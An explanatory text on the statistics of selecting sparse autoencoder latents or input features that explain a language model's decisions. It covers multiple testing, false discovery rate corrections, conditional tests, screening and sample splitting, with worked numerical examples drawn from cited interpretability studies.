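# Selecting the features that explain a model's decisions, and controlling false discoveries

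## Why searching many features produces false findings

Feature selection means picking, from a large pool of measured quantities, the few that account for some outcome. Geneticists do this when they search thousands of genes for the handful related to a disease, and neural network researchers do it when they want to explain a model's decisions. Here, a *candidate feature* is any unit inside the network, or any factor in its input, that the analysis could select as part of an explanation.

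Suppose a language model classifies film reviews as positive or negative. An analyst wants to know which of 32,768 internal units, the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), explain a positive verdict. The analyst collects a few thousand reviews, records how active each latent is on each review, and looks for latents whose activity correlates with the verdict.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, ran a smaller version of this analysis on 4,096 film-review sentences. Enkhbayar tested only the 512 latents with the highest average activity, out of 32,768 for one layer of Pythia-70M, a small open language model. The outcome was the label that human readers gave each review, which differs from the model's verdict whenever the model gets a review wrong. The running example instead uses the model's verdict as the outcome, measured as the log-probability of "positive"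 as the next word minus the log-probability of "negative".

### Activations, neurons and latents

A language model converts each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which adds to those numbers. The numbers at a given layer are called the model's activations at that layer. In Pythia-70M, the list has 512 entries, which are loosely called neurons. Individual neurons are poor candidates for explaining a model's decisions because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

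Superposition is a common explanation for why this happens, and it also explains why analysts work with far more latents than there are neurons. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. A network could therefore represent each of many thousands of concepts with its own direction. These directions would interfere, so that activity along one looks like faint activity along others. If most concepts are absent from most inputs, interference is rare and does little harm. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in very small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present in most inputs, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the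 time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

It is less certain whether large language models do the same. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, still describes superposition as a hypothesis. Neurons can respond to several concepts even when the network has enough neurons, and sparse autoencoders can find interpretable units even where there is no superposition.

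A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that re-describes the activations of the first. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the re-description of an activation vector **x** as

**x** = *f*₁(**x**)**v**₁ + *f*₂(**x**)**v**₂ + … + *f*ₘ(**x**)**v**ₘ + **b** + **ε**(**x**).

Each **v**ᵢ is a fixed direction, and *f*ᵢ(**x**) is the amount of that direction in this activation. Together they make up one latent. **b** is a constant, and **ε**(**x**) is the part of the activation that the autoencoder doesn't reproduce. Training penalises both the size of this error and the total size of the *f*ᵢ, and the second penalty drives most of the *f*ᵢ to zero on any given token. Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders for Pythia-70M with 64 latents for each of the model's 512 dimensions, which gives the 32,768 latents in the running example. (Enkhbayar puts the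 ratio at 8, which does not fit the number of latents.) The error term in their autoencoders accounted for between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations, so part of what determines a verdict may not pass through any latent.

An autoencoder's latents depend on how it was trained, so they are not a fixed inventory of what the model knows. Barez and colleagues report that two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points often share fewer than half their latents. Some latents are near-duplicates that activate together. A latent in a small autoencoder may split into several narrower ones in a larger autoencoder, and in a badly tuned one between a tenth and a half of the latents hardly ever activate. So 32,768 is an upper limit on the number of live candidates from one layer. An analyst who covers every layer has many more. *How Much Do Circuits Tell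 Us?* (2026) describes an analysis of a 26-layer Gemma model with 16,384 latents per layer, or 425,984 in all, of which about 10,700 to 31,100 received a nonzero score on any one example.

Input factors pose the same selection problem, because the analyst still scores a long list of candidates and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The candidates might be the ten thousand or more distinct words in the reviews, the 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 photograph, or the few hundred columns of a bank's table of loan applicants. Scores for input factors support a different kind of explanation, since they describe how the input influences the output but not the mechanism in between.

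The length of the list matters because the analyst does not know beforehand what to look for. Someone who suspects that the model reacts to sarcasm needs to test only for sarcasm. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs tend to perform worse than simpler methods when the concept is known at the outset, and are mainly useful for finding concepts the researcher could not have named. If they are right, SAEs are most useful when the number of tests is largest.

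### From one test to 32,768

For a single latent, the analyst claims that its activity differs, over all reviews of this kind, between those that receive a positive verdict and those that receive a negative one. The *null hypothesis* is that there is no such difference, and a *null feature* is a candidate for which the null hypothesis is true. Even a null latent will show some difference in any finite sample, because no two groups of reviews are alike. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a difference at least as large as the one in the sample. People very often mistake it for the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

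If the test is well behaved, the p-value of a null latent is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A rule that selects every latent with a p-value below 0.05 therefore selects each null latent with a probability of one in twenty. The *power* of the rule is the probability that it selects a latent for which the claim is true. Power rises with the strength of the link and the number of reviews.

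Now suppose that 50 of the 32,768 latents are truly linked to the verdict, that power is 80% for each of them, and that the analyst tests every latent at 0.05. The expected results are

- true selections: 50 × 0.80 = 40
- false selections: 32,718 × 0.05 ≈ 1,636

The search returns about 1,676 latents, and about 98% of them are null. Nothing has gone wrong with any individual test. Each one has the 5% error rate that it ought to have, but the 5% is a share of the null latents tested, whereas the analyst who reads the results cares about the share of null latents among those selected. With *m*₀ null latents, *m*₁ linked ones and a threshold α, that second share is roughly

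α*m*₀ / (α*m*₀ + power × *m*₁),

and it depends heavily on how rare the linked latents are.

| Linked latents | Power | True selections | False selections | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 40 | 1,636 | 98% |
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 1,636 | 97% |
| 500 | 80% | 400 | 1,613 | 80% |
| 5,000 | 80% | 4,000 | 1,388 | 26% |

The second row deserves a moment. An analyst who gathers enough reviews to detect every linked latent without fail still ends up with a list that is 97% false, since more reviews raise the power and do nothing to the 5%. What would help is a pool in which linked latents are common, and the analyst has no way of knowing in advance whether that is so. (The figure of 50 is an assumption for the sake of the sum. Nobody has an independent count.)

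The number of selected latents doesn't reveal the problem either. If no latents were linked to the verdict, the same rule would select about 1,638 of them on average, with a standard deviation of about 39 if the tests were independent. The 50 linked latents raise the average by about 38, so an analyst who sees 1,676 selections can't tell from that number whether the pool contains 50 real links or none. Enkhbayar warns that someone who searches 32,000 latents for sentiment might find hundreds that seem correlated with it, most of them false, though hundreds is a low estimate for a threshold of 0.05.

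One of the two main measures of error for a whole search is the *family-wise error rate*, the probability of selecting at least one null feature. For independent tests of *k* null features at 0.05, it is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which passes one half at 14 tests, reaches 99.4% at 100, and is effectively 1 at 32,718. Latents are not independent of one another, so the exact formula does not apply to them, but the expected count of 1,636 false selections does not rely on independence.

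The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the expected share of null features among those selected, with the share counted as zero when the search selects nothing. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) proposed it as a less strict alternative to the family-wise error rate. If every candidate is null, the share of false selections is 1 whenever the search selects anything, so the FDR is the probability of selecting anything, which is also the family-wise error rate. If some candidates are truly linked, one false selection among many true ones counts in full towards the family-wise rate but only as a small fraction towards the FDR, which is then lower.

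Whether an analyst should control the family-wise rate or the FDR depends on how the selected latents will be used. If a single wrong latent would spoil the explanation, the analyst should control the family-wise rate. If the selected latents will be checked further, an FDR of 10% is acceptable. At that rate, about four of 40 selected latents would be null. In the running example the FDR is about 98%, and lowering it requires a correction that makes the threshold depend on the number of tests.

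### Four sources of spurious selection

Testing many features is only one reason a search can select meaningless ones, and the other reasons need different remedies. When an analyst tests many latents, some null latents will pass any fixed threshold by luck. When features are correlated, a latent that has no effect on the verdict can pass because it is active on the same reviews as a latent that does. If the analyst selects latents and measures their strength on the same set of reviews, the luck that got them selected also inflates their measured strength. Finally, the result of a Bayesian analysis may reflect the analyst's assumptions, because the analysis starts from a prior probability that each latent belongs in the explanation. A seemingly harmless prior of one half amounts to expecting 16,384 relevant latents before seeing any reviews.

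### Chance results and misread associations

These sources cause two kinds of error. One is a *chance result*, a link that exists only in the sample. Running many tests and reusing data both produce chance results. Testing on new reviews exposes them, but one retest can leave many on the list. If an analyst retests the 1,676 selected latents at 0.05 on a new set of reviews of the same size, about 32 of the 40 linked latents pass again, and so do about 82 of the 1,636 null ones. That leaves 114 latents on the list, of which 72% are still false.

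A *misread association* is a real association that the analyst wrongly takes for a cause. Suppose a latent is active on the names of much-loved directors, but the model's later layers don't use it to compute the verdict. Reviews that mention these directors tend to be favourable, so the latent's activity is associated with positive verdicts in every sample. More reviews will only lower its p-value, and correcting for the number of tests won't remove it, because the hypothesis of no association is false. The latent is null for the claim that it helps produce the verdict, which the analyst hasn't tested.

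*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which takes its title from a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead salmon, makes much the same distinction. It classifies a failure to correct for multiple comparisons as estimation error, and has a separate category for measuring a different quantity from the one the claim is about. Its example of the second is an analyst who decodes a concept from a network's activations and then reports that the network computes it.

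There is evidence that the second error occurs with SAE latents in practice. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and the model assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A method that ranks latents by statistical association had selected 39 for the task. Setting the top-ranked latent to zero barely changed the probability. Setting the 23rd-ranked latent to zero instead raised it to 0.403, even though this changed the activations much less. Guo and colleagues chose the example after the fact, using a rule that required this kind of contrast, so it shows that the contrast can occur but not how often. In their wider comparison, across four pairings of a model with an SAE, removing sets of latents chosen by correlation also had smaller effects than removing sets chosen by estimated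 effect.

Sometimes association cannot separate the candidate features at all. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using biographies in which gender perfectly predicted profession. Any latent that tracked gender therefore predicted the label exactly as well as one that tracked profession, and adding more biographies from the same source would not have separated them. On balanced data, where gender and profession varied separately, the classifier's output matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession only 61.9%. After a person reviewed the influential latents and removed those that seemed irrelevant to the job, the classifier identified the profession correctly 88.5% of the time.

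## Stating the claim, narrowing the candidates and splitting the data

The analyst has to decide what to claim before searching for features, because each claim has its own null hypothesis and needs its own kind of evidence. For example, in the biographies that Marks and colleagues used, selecting a latent that tracks gender is correct if the analyst claims only that the latent predicts the label, but it is a false discovery if the analyst claims that the latent carries information about the job.

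### Three claims and their null hypotheses

In the running example, *x*ⱼ is the activity of latent *j* on a review (say, its highest value on any token), and *y* is the verdict.

A *marginal association* is a link between *x*ⱼ and *y*, measured without accounting for any other latents. The null hypothesis is that *x*ⱼ and *y* are independent, meaning the latent's activity doesn't help predict the verdict.

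A *conditional association* between a latent *x*ⱼ and *y* is one that remains once the other 32,767 latents are known. The null hypothesis is that *x*ⱼ and *y* are independent given those other latents. A latent can predict *y* well on its own and still add nothing to a prediction that already uses the rest.

An *intervention effect* is the change in the model's output when the analyst alters the latent in a specified way. *Ablation* removes the latent's contribution or replaces it with a reference value, and *steering* adds a multiple of the latent's direction to the activations. The null hypothesis is that the alteration leaves the verdict unchanged, on average over the reviews. To test it, the analyst can run each review through the model with and without the alteration and compare the two verdicts. A useful claim also specifies the alteration, the tokens where it applies and the smallest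 shift that counts. The minimum is needed because ablating an active latent nearly always shifts the log-probabilities slightly.

Published work often states this third claim incompletely. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) searched ten papers for a section setting out the assumptions under which an observed effect identifies a cause, and found none. For latents, those assumptions include that the autoencoder has recovered the directions the model really uses, and that each latent stands for one concept rather than a blend. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, so the result can't be used to estimate how common the omission is. Their second audit, of 30 papers, is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the two coders worked from titles and abstracts, which wouldn't be expected to contain such a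 section.

### A feature that predicts without contributing

Suppose that *y* = *x*₁ + *e*, where *x*₁ and the noise *e* are independent and each has a variance of 1. A second feature, *x*₂, has a correlation of 0.8 with *x*₁, is independent of *e* and plays no part in *y*. Then

- the correlation of *x*₁ with *y* is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71
- the correlation of *x*₂ with *y* is 0.8 × 0.71 ≈ 0.57

Over 100 reviews, a correlation of 0.57 has a p-value of about one in a billion. Dividing the 0.05 threshold by 32,768, a very strict correction for the size of the search, gives 0.0000015. The p-value for *x*₂ is still far below this threshold, as it should be, because *x*₂ really is associated with *y*.

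The *partial correlation* of *x*₂ with *y*, given *x*₁, however, is zero. To compute it, the analyst regresses both *x*₂ and *y* on *x*₁ and correlates the residuals. These are *x*₂ − 0.8*x*₁ and the noise *e*, which are unrelated. The partial correlation of *x*₁ with *y*, given *x*₂, is 0.51. So *x*₂ is null for both the conditional claim and the intervention claim, while *x*₁ is null for neither.

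Conditioning worked here because the analyst had *x*₁ exactly. Suppose the analyst has only a noisy record of *x*₁, with an error variance of 0.25. The partial correlation of *x*₂ with *y* given that record is 0.21, even though *x*₂ still has no effect. Latents are likely to be imperfect records too, because an autoencoder leaves part of each activation unexplained. Duplicates cause the opposite problem. If *x*₂ were an exact copy of *x*₁, neither would add information to the other, so the conditional null hypothesis would be true of both, even if the model used both to compute the verdict. Neither marginal nor conditional association can show whether a feature has an intervention effect without further assumptions, so the intervention tests described later are needed to establish one.

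### Why conditional tests need assumptions

A partial correlation of zero is equivalent to conditional independence when the variables are jointly Gaussian. Latent activities are far from Gaussian because they are mostly zero with occasional large values, so an analyst might hope for a test that works for any distribution.

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved a limit on tests of whether *x* and *y* are independent given a continuous variable *z*. If a test keeps its false-positive rate at or below α for every distribution in which *x* and *y* are independent given *z*, its power is at most α against every distribution in which they are not, at any sample size. At α = 0.05, the analyst would do as well by ignoring the reviews and selecting each latent at random with a probability of 0.05.

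The reason, roughly, is that a continuous *z* can carry information in its far decimal places. For any sample in which *x* and *y* look dependent given *z*, another distribution could produce nearly the same numbers while those far digits determine *x*. Under that distribution, *x* and *y* are independent given *z*, and no finite sample can rule it out. If *z* takes only two values, the analyst can avoid this problem by testing for independence within each group and combining the results. Marginal independence can also be tested, using a *permutation test*, which shuffles the verdicts among the reviews many times and counts how often the link in the shuffled data is as strong as the real one.

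Anyone who tests a conditional claim must therefore rule out part of the null hypothesis in advance. One way is to know how *x* is distributed given *z*, and the synthetic copies in a later section rely on this. Shah and Peters offer another, the generalised covariance measure:

1. Predict *x* from *z*, and *y* from *z*, with any regression method.
2. On each review, multiply the two prediction errors together.
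3. Test whether the average product differs from zero.

The test is valid if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors in estimating the conditional averages shrinks faster than 1/*n*. This is a fairly mild requirement when *z* is a handful of variables. With 32,767 latents in *z* and a few thousand reviews, the regressions need a further assumption, such as that only a few latents matter. The test also misses any link whose sign varies with *z* so that the products of the residuals average out to zero.

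### Screening the candidates

Because of these difficulties, an analyst will usually want to narrow the pool of candidate features before testing any of them. Having fewer candidates also allows a milder correction for multiple tests, provided the analyst doesn't use the outcome to choose them.

| Screen | Uses the verdict? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Drop latents active on very few reviews | No | A rare latent that decides the verdict when it is active |
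| Drop latents active on most reviews | No | A latent that is always on and matters through its strength |
| Drop latents whose activity has low variance | No | A latent whose small variations have large effects in later layers |
| Keep latents with the largest class-mean difference | Yes | A latent that matters only in combination with others |

A floor on activity makes sense because some latents are active too rarely to pass the test. Suppose the analyst has 500 positive and 500 negative reviews and compares how often each latent is active in the two groups. If a latent is active on only three reviews, the strongest possible result is that all three have the same verdict, which happens by chance about a quarter of the time. To reach a threshold of 0.05/32,768, a latent must be active on at least 21 reviews, all with the same verdict. Dropping the latents active on 20 or fewer therefore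 loses no discoveries from this test, though an ablation might show that some of them have a large effect on the few reviews where they are active.

Genetics has used such screens for years. *Moderated estimation of fold change and dispersion for RNA-seq data with DESeq2* describes a widely used tool for comparing gene activity. The tool omits weakly active genes from the correction, which requires the screen to be independent of the test statistic when the null hypothesis is true. Van Iterson, Boer and Menezes (2010) explain in *Filtering, FDR and power* that a screen biases the correction unless it is equally likely to remove null candidates at every p-value. A permutation test meets this condition for any screen that uses only the activities, because shuffling the verdicts makes every p-value about equally likely whatever the activities are. Other tests are not guaranteed to meet it, especially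 when the activities are mostly zero.

Variance screens have a further weakness, which is that variance depends on the scale of measurement. In the case studies of *Filtering for increased power for microarray data analysis*, screening genes by variance on the original scale led to more discoveries, but screening on a logarithmic scale did harm under two of the three ways of preparing the data. The activity of a latent has no natural scale either. (And if the analyst first standardises every latent to a variance of 1, as many pipelines do, the screen has nothing left to work with.)

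Screening latents by class-mean difference and then testing them on the same reviews can produce too many false discoveries, because the screen in effect tests every latent, while the correction accounts only for those kept. Suppose all 32,768 latents are null. An analyst keeps the 100 that look most relevant, those with the largest standardised differences between positive and negative reviews, and tests them on the same reviews at 0.05/100 = 0.0005. About 16 will pass, since 32,768 × 0.0005 ≈ 16.

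Screening on marginal association can also discard a feature that matters. Suppose the earlier example were *y* = *x*₁ − 0.8*x*₂ + *e*. Then *x*₂ contributes directly to *y*, but its contribution exactly cancels the association it gets through *x*₁, so its correlation with *y* is zero. The screen would discard *x*₂, and no later stage could recover it.

### A staged search in practice

In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) combined several of these screens to find properties of a text that change how people respond to it, such as what makes a remark at a city council meeting seem civil. They started from labelled texts (civil or uncivil, Republican or Democratic, hostile or supportive towards an out-group) and narrowed down the latents of three language models in stages.

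The first screens did not use the labels. One, adapted from the method for finding topics in document collections in *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025), removed latents whose published descriptions contained words such as "punctuation", "code" or "math". Others removed latents active in more than 1% of the autoencoder's training data or more than 70% of the study's own texts, and latents with zero variance. These screens can discard relevant latents, since exclamation marks may well affect how civil a remark seems and a latent's description can be wrong. Apart from the zero-variance rule, the pipeline sets no minimum activity, so rare latents remain candidates.

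Feldman and colleagues used the labels in the next stages. They standardised the activities, kept the 16 to 256 latents whose mean activity differed most between the classes, and fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. They ranked latents by their median position across several fits, then picked by hand those that ranked high and had descriptions matching the concept. Finally, they generated 607,500 new texts by steering three latents per layer, and estimated each latent's effect by comparing texts in which it was strongly present with texts in which it was weakly present.

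Steering also changes other properties of a text, so a plain comparison of the two groups is biased. Controlling for a full numerical summary of the text fails too, because the latent's strength can be inferred from the summary. Feldman and colleagues removed that information from the summary before controlling for it, which reduced the bias in their simulations. The outcomes were synthetic, with a true average effect of 5, so the simulations provide evidence about the estimator but don't show whether any selected latent changes how civil a reader finds a remark. An experiment with real readers would provide new outcomes that chance patterns in the original labels could not affect.

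### Choosing and testing on separate data

If 32,768 independent latents are all null, the smallest of their p-values will be around 1/32,768, or 0.00003, by luck alone. On 1,000 texts, that p-value corresponds to a correlation of about 0.13. An analyst who reported that latent as if it were the only one tested would appear to have very strong evidence for a link that does not exist.

Combining several selected latents increases the correlation that can arise by chance. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) derives how strongly the best combination of *s* null candidates correlates with an outcome. For independent candidates and a large sample of *n* texts, *n* times the squared correlation behaves like the sum of the *s* largest of the squared standard normal variables, one for each candidate. By this rule, the best ten of 32,768 null latents would together reach a correlation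 of about 0.38 with the verdict on 1,000 texts. Chance correlations are larger in smaller samples. Fan and colleagues took the activity of one gene in 90 people and searched 47,292 other measurements for predictors. With that many independent null candidates, the strongest single correlation would be around 0.4. A selection of 25 measurements gave a fit that correlated 0.92 with the gene's activity, and they argue that this figure should be compared with the best fit that 25 null candidates could achieve, which is far above zero.

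*Sample splitting* removes the problem. The analyst randomly divides the texts into two parts, chooses latents on one part by any method, and tests the chosen latents on the other, the *held-out data*. Because the held-out texts were not used to choose the latents, being chosen gives a null latent no advantage on them. The analyst still has to correct for the number of latents chosen, as the retest in the previous section showed, but not for the thousands rejected.

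Splitting the data reduces power. Suppose a latent has a true correlation of 0.15 with the verdict, nearly all the others are null, and the analyst has 1,000 reviews. Testing every latent on all the reviews at a threshold of 0.05/32,768 detects this one about 49% of the time. If the analyst instead uses 500 reviews to pick the strongest 100 latents and the other 500 to test them at 0.05/100, this latent is picked 66% of the time and, when picked, passes the test 46% of the time. Its overall chance of detection falls to about 30%.

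So splitting is a poor choice when you can correct for the whole search. It is more useful when no formula describes the search, as when a person reads descriptions and picks the promising ones. Penalised regressions also invalidate ordinary p-values for the features they select, and the section on the lasso covers the remedies. If the texts are sentences cut from longer reviews, all the sentences from one review belong on the same side of the split.

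Held-out data also corrects overestimates of an effect's size. With 1,000 reviews and a threshold of 0.05/32,768, a latent needs a sample correlation of at least 0.15 to pass. A latent with a true correlation of 0.10 passes only about 5% of the time, when chance inflates its sample correlation, and the average sample correlation in those cases is 0.16. Anyone who reads only about the selected latents will therefore overestimate the correlation by more than half. On held-out reviews, the same latent's correlation averages 0.10.

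### Latents that respond to the wording of reasoning

Testing on held-out texts from the same source cannot show that an association has been misinterpreted. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in the search for "reasoning features". Researchers often look for these features by comparing how latents activate on step-by-step reasoning and on ordinary text. But the two kinds of text also differ in wording. Step-by-step solutions contain many phrases like "first, I need to", so a latent that detects those phrases will separate the two sets as well as one that detects reasoning.

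Ma and colleagues sampled 1,000 passages from either a set of worked mathematics problems or a set of reasoned answers to general questions, and 1,000 from a collection of web text. They ranked latents by the difference in mean activity between the two samples, divided by the pooled standard deviation (Cohen's *d*), and took the top 100 for each combination of model, layer and dataset. Each selected latent also had to have a p-value of at most 0.01 after a strict correction for the number of latents, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

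Ma and colleagues then inserted a few of the words most associated with each latent into 500 web passages that contained no reasoning, and compared the latent's activity on these with its activity on 500 unaltered passages. In the 14 main combinations, between 45% and 90% of the latents became more active by at least 0.2 standard deviations. On the older Gemma-2 models, the share was as low as 43%. They tried eight ways of inserting the words and counted the best, which is a small search in itself, but this can't explain much of the result, because with 500 passages on each side a difference of 0.2 is more than three standard errors. A better objection is that 0.2 is a low threshold. At 0.8, the share was between 23% and 66%. A latent that responds to a phrase might also respond to reasoning.

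For latents that the inserted words did not affect, the language model Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each latent detected and wrote counterexamples. One latent was active on passages containing a plan for an answer, but it was also strongly active on travel directions of the form "to reach the ruins, tourists first need to", and inactive on paraphrases of the original passages. None of the 248 latents examined this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

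None of the 248 latents passed, which is striking, but the standard was severe. The language model had up to ten rounds to find three failures of each kind, and few detectors would pass such a test. Some of its paraphrases also condensed a worked solution into a bare statement of the method, which may no longer contain the reasoning. The result would be stronger evidence if the same procedure had passed a latent already known to track reasoning. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single latents chosen by contrast, and allow that reasoning may be spread over many latents.

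The overlap between datasets provides independent evidence that doesn't rely on a language model's judgement. For the Gemma-3 models, the top 100 latents from the mathematics problems and the top 100 from the general questions had between 11 and 32 in common. Two random choices of 100 from 16,384 would share fewer than one on average, so the selections are not arbitrary. Still, most latents that marked reasoning in one dataset did not make the list in the other, which an analyst would not have discovered by splitting either dataset in half. This is what one would expect if many of the latents respond to the style of a particular collection.

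Ma and colleagues also suggest why autoencoders might favour such cues. In a simplified model of the sparsity penalty, each component of an activation shrinks towards zero by a fixed amount, and components smaller than that amount become zero. If the amount is 0.3, a cue that always lies along one direction with a size of 1 keeps a size of 0.7. Reasoning that varies from text to text, with the same total size spread at random over 100 directions, has a typical size of 0.1 in each, so only about 0.04% of its squared length remains. This is only a possible mechanism, because the model represents reasoning as random variation and uses perfectly separate directions.

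They also steered three of the top latents in one model, at twice their highest natural activity, and describe the changes in accuracy as minimal or negative. On a set of hard science questions, accuracy fell sharply, from 37.9% to 13.6% for one latent and to 20.2% for another. So these latents had an intervention effect on the answers, whether or not they track reasoning. The effect may not be specific to these latents, because such a strong push along almost any direction could damage a model's answers, and the experiment included no random direction for comparison.

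## Testing features one at a time and correcting for the number of tests

The simplest search tests each candidate feature separately. The analyst computes one statistic per feature, converts it to a p-value, and compares the p-values with a threshold that depends on the number of tests. The statistics below support only claims of marginal association, but the same corrections work for p-values from conditional tests and interventions.

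### From a statistic to a p-value

Suppose the analyst has 500 positive and 500 negative reviews. One simple statistic for a latent is the share of positive reviews on which it is active minus the share of negative reviews on which it is active. The analyst could also use the difference in mean activity, a rank test (which is less sensitive to a few extreme values), or the correlation between the latent's activity and the verdict. It is best to choose one before seeing any results, because trying all four and keeping the best multiplies the number of tests by four.

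A latent might be active on 60 of the positive reviews and 30 of the negative ones, a difference of 6 percentage points. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives a standard error of 1.8 points, so the difference is 3.3 standard errors from zero and the p-value is 0.0009. The formula treats the difference as normally distributed, which is a poor approximation for a latent that is rarely active. A permutation test avoids this approximation. About 12 in 10,000 random shuffles of the verdicts give a difference of at least 6 points in either direction, so the p-value is about 0.0012.

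*Permutation inference for the general linear model* explains that the shuffling must be consistent with the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is that a latent is independent of the verdict, any verdict could have gone with any review, so the verdicts can be shuffled freely. Free shuffling is not valid for testing a conditional claim, because it also breaks the links between the verdict and all the other latents.

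A p-value of 0.0012 would be convincing if this were the only latent tested. But among 32,718 null latents, about 40 would have a p-value at least as small.

### Three corrections

Let *m* be the number of tests, α the chosen level, and *p*₍ₖ₎ the *k*th smallest p-value.

The *Bonferroni* correction selects every feature with a p-value of at most α/*m*. It keeps the family-wise error rate at or below α.

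The *Benjamini-Hochberg* procedure (BH) controls the FDR:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest *k* for which *p*₍ₖ₎ ≤ α*k*/*m*.
3. Select the features with the *k* smallest p-values, or none if no *k* qualifies.

The *Benjamini-Yekutieli* procedure (BY) also controls the FDR, but with a stricter threshold:

1. Compute *L* = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*.
2. Run BH at level α/*L* instead of α.

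For ten tests, *L* is 2.93. At a level of 0.1, the thresholds for ten example p-values are as follows.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | BH | BY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0034 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0068 |
| 3 | 0.019 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.0102 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.0137 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0171 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.0205 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.0239 |
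| 8 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.0273 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.0307 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.0341 |

BH selects five features, because the fifth p-value is the last one below its threshold. Bonferroni and BY each select two. Because BH's second step looks for the largest p-value below its threshold, BH can select a feature whose own p-value misses its threshold. For example, if the third, fourth and fifth p-values were 0.031, 0.032 and 0.033, the third would miss its threshold of 0.03, but BH would still select it because the fifth is below its threshold of 0.05.

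BH works because its threshold rises with the number of features it selects. When it selects *k* features, the threshold is α*k*/*m*, and each null feature's p-value has a probability of α*k*/*m* of falling below it. There are at most *m* null features, so the analyst can expect at most about α*k* false selections among the *k*, a share of α. This argument is loose because *k* depends on the p-values. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (Wang, 2022) gives a short, rigorous proof that the FDR of BH is exactly α*m*₀/*m*, where *m*₀ is the number of null features, if the null p-values are uniform and independent of one another and of the rest. So if five of the ten features above were null, the FDR would be 5% rather than 10%.

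In this example, BH selects the same five features as testing at 0.1 without any correction, because half the p-values are small. If the analyst added 90 more features, all with p-values above 0.1, BH would select only the first. The evidence about the other four would be unchanged, but they would no longer stand out from what chance produces among 100 features.

### When the tests depend on one another

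Bonferroni's guarantee holds however the tests depend on each other, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. BH's guarantee needs a condition on that dependence, and Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, proved that BH still controls the FDR under *positive regression dependence*. Roughly, a small p-value for a null feature must never make small p-values elsewhere less likely. In the version that Wang uses, *A* is any set of lists of p-values such that raising any entry of a list in *A* gives another list in *A*. For every such *A* and every null feature *i*, the probability that the p-values fall in *A*, given that *p*ᵢ ≤ *x*, must not decrease as *x* increases.

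One-sided tests meet this condition when the test statistics are jointly Gaussian and none of their correlations is negative. Tests on latents are not guaranteed to meet it. A latent for praise and a latent for complaints may rarely be active on the same review, which can make their test statistics negatively correlated. Most searches also use two-sided tests, which this result doesn't cover.

Without the condition, the FDR of BH can be as high as *L*α*m*₀/*m*, and BY divides α by *L* to compensate. The factor *L* comes from a worst case in which BH selects exactly *r* features whenever a null p-value lands between α(*r* − 1)/*m* and α*r*/*m*. The p-value lands there with probability α/*m*, and the null feature then makes up 1/*r* of the selection, which adds α/(*mr*) to the FDR. Summing over all values of *r* gives (α/*m*)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*) for each null feature.

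For 32,768 tests, *L* is 10.97, so BY lowers every BH threshold by a factor of about 11. This is a high price for protection against an arrangement that real latents have no reason to follow. BY can even be stricter than Bonferroni. At the same α, its threshold for the *k*th p-value is *k*/10.97 times Bonferroni's, so BY is the more lenient of the two only if it selects at least 11 latents. Since the family-wise error rate is never lower than the FDR, Bonferroni also controls the FDR under any dependence, and an analyst who expects only a few discoveries loses nothing by using it. (For e-values, which come up in a later section, a version of BH works under any dependence without this penalty.)

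BH is usually a reasonable choice for latents. *False Discovery Rate Control Under General Dependence By Symmetrized Data Aggregation* (2020) cites results that BH is valid for large numbers of tests if the dependence is weak, but warns that dependence can change the mean and variance of the number of false positives. Suppose all 32,768 latents were null and came in groups of ten exact copies. An uncorrected search at 0.05 would still select about 1,638 on average, but the standard deviation would rise from 39 to about 125, because the copies in each group pass or fail together. The FDR is an average over repeated searches, so with correlated latents an FDR of 10% can mean that most searches return no false discoveries and a few return many.

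### What the corrections cost in data

In the running example, each test had 80% power to detect a linked latent at an uncorrected threshold of 0.05. With the same reviews, BH at 0.1 would find two or three of the 50 linked latents, and Bonferroni at 0.05 would find about one. The table shows roughly how many more reviews the analyst would need to find 40 of the 50 again, if all 50 links are equally strong.

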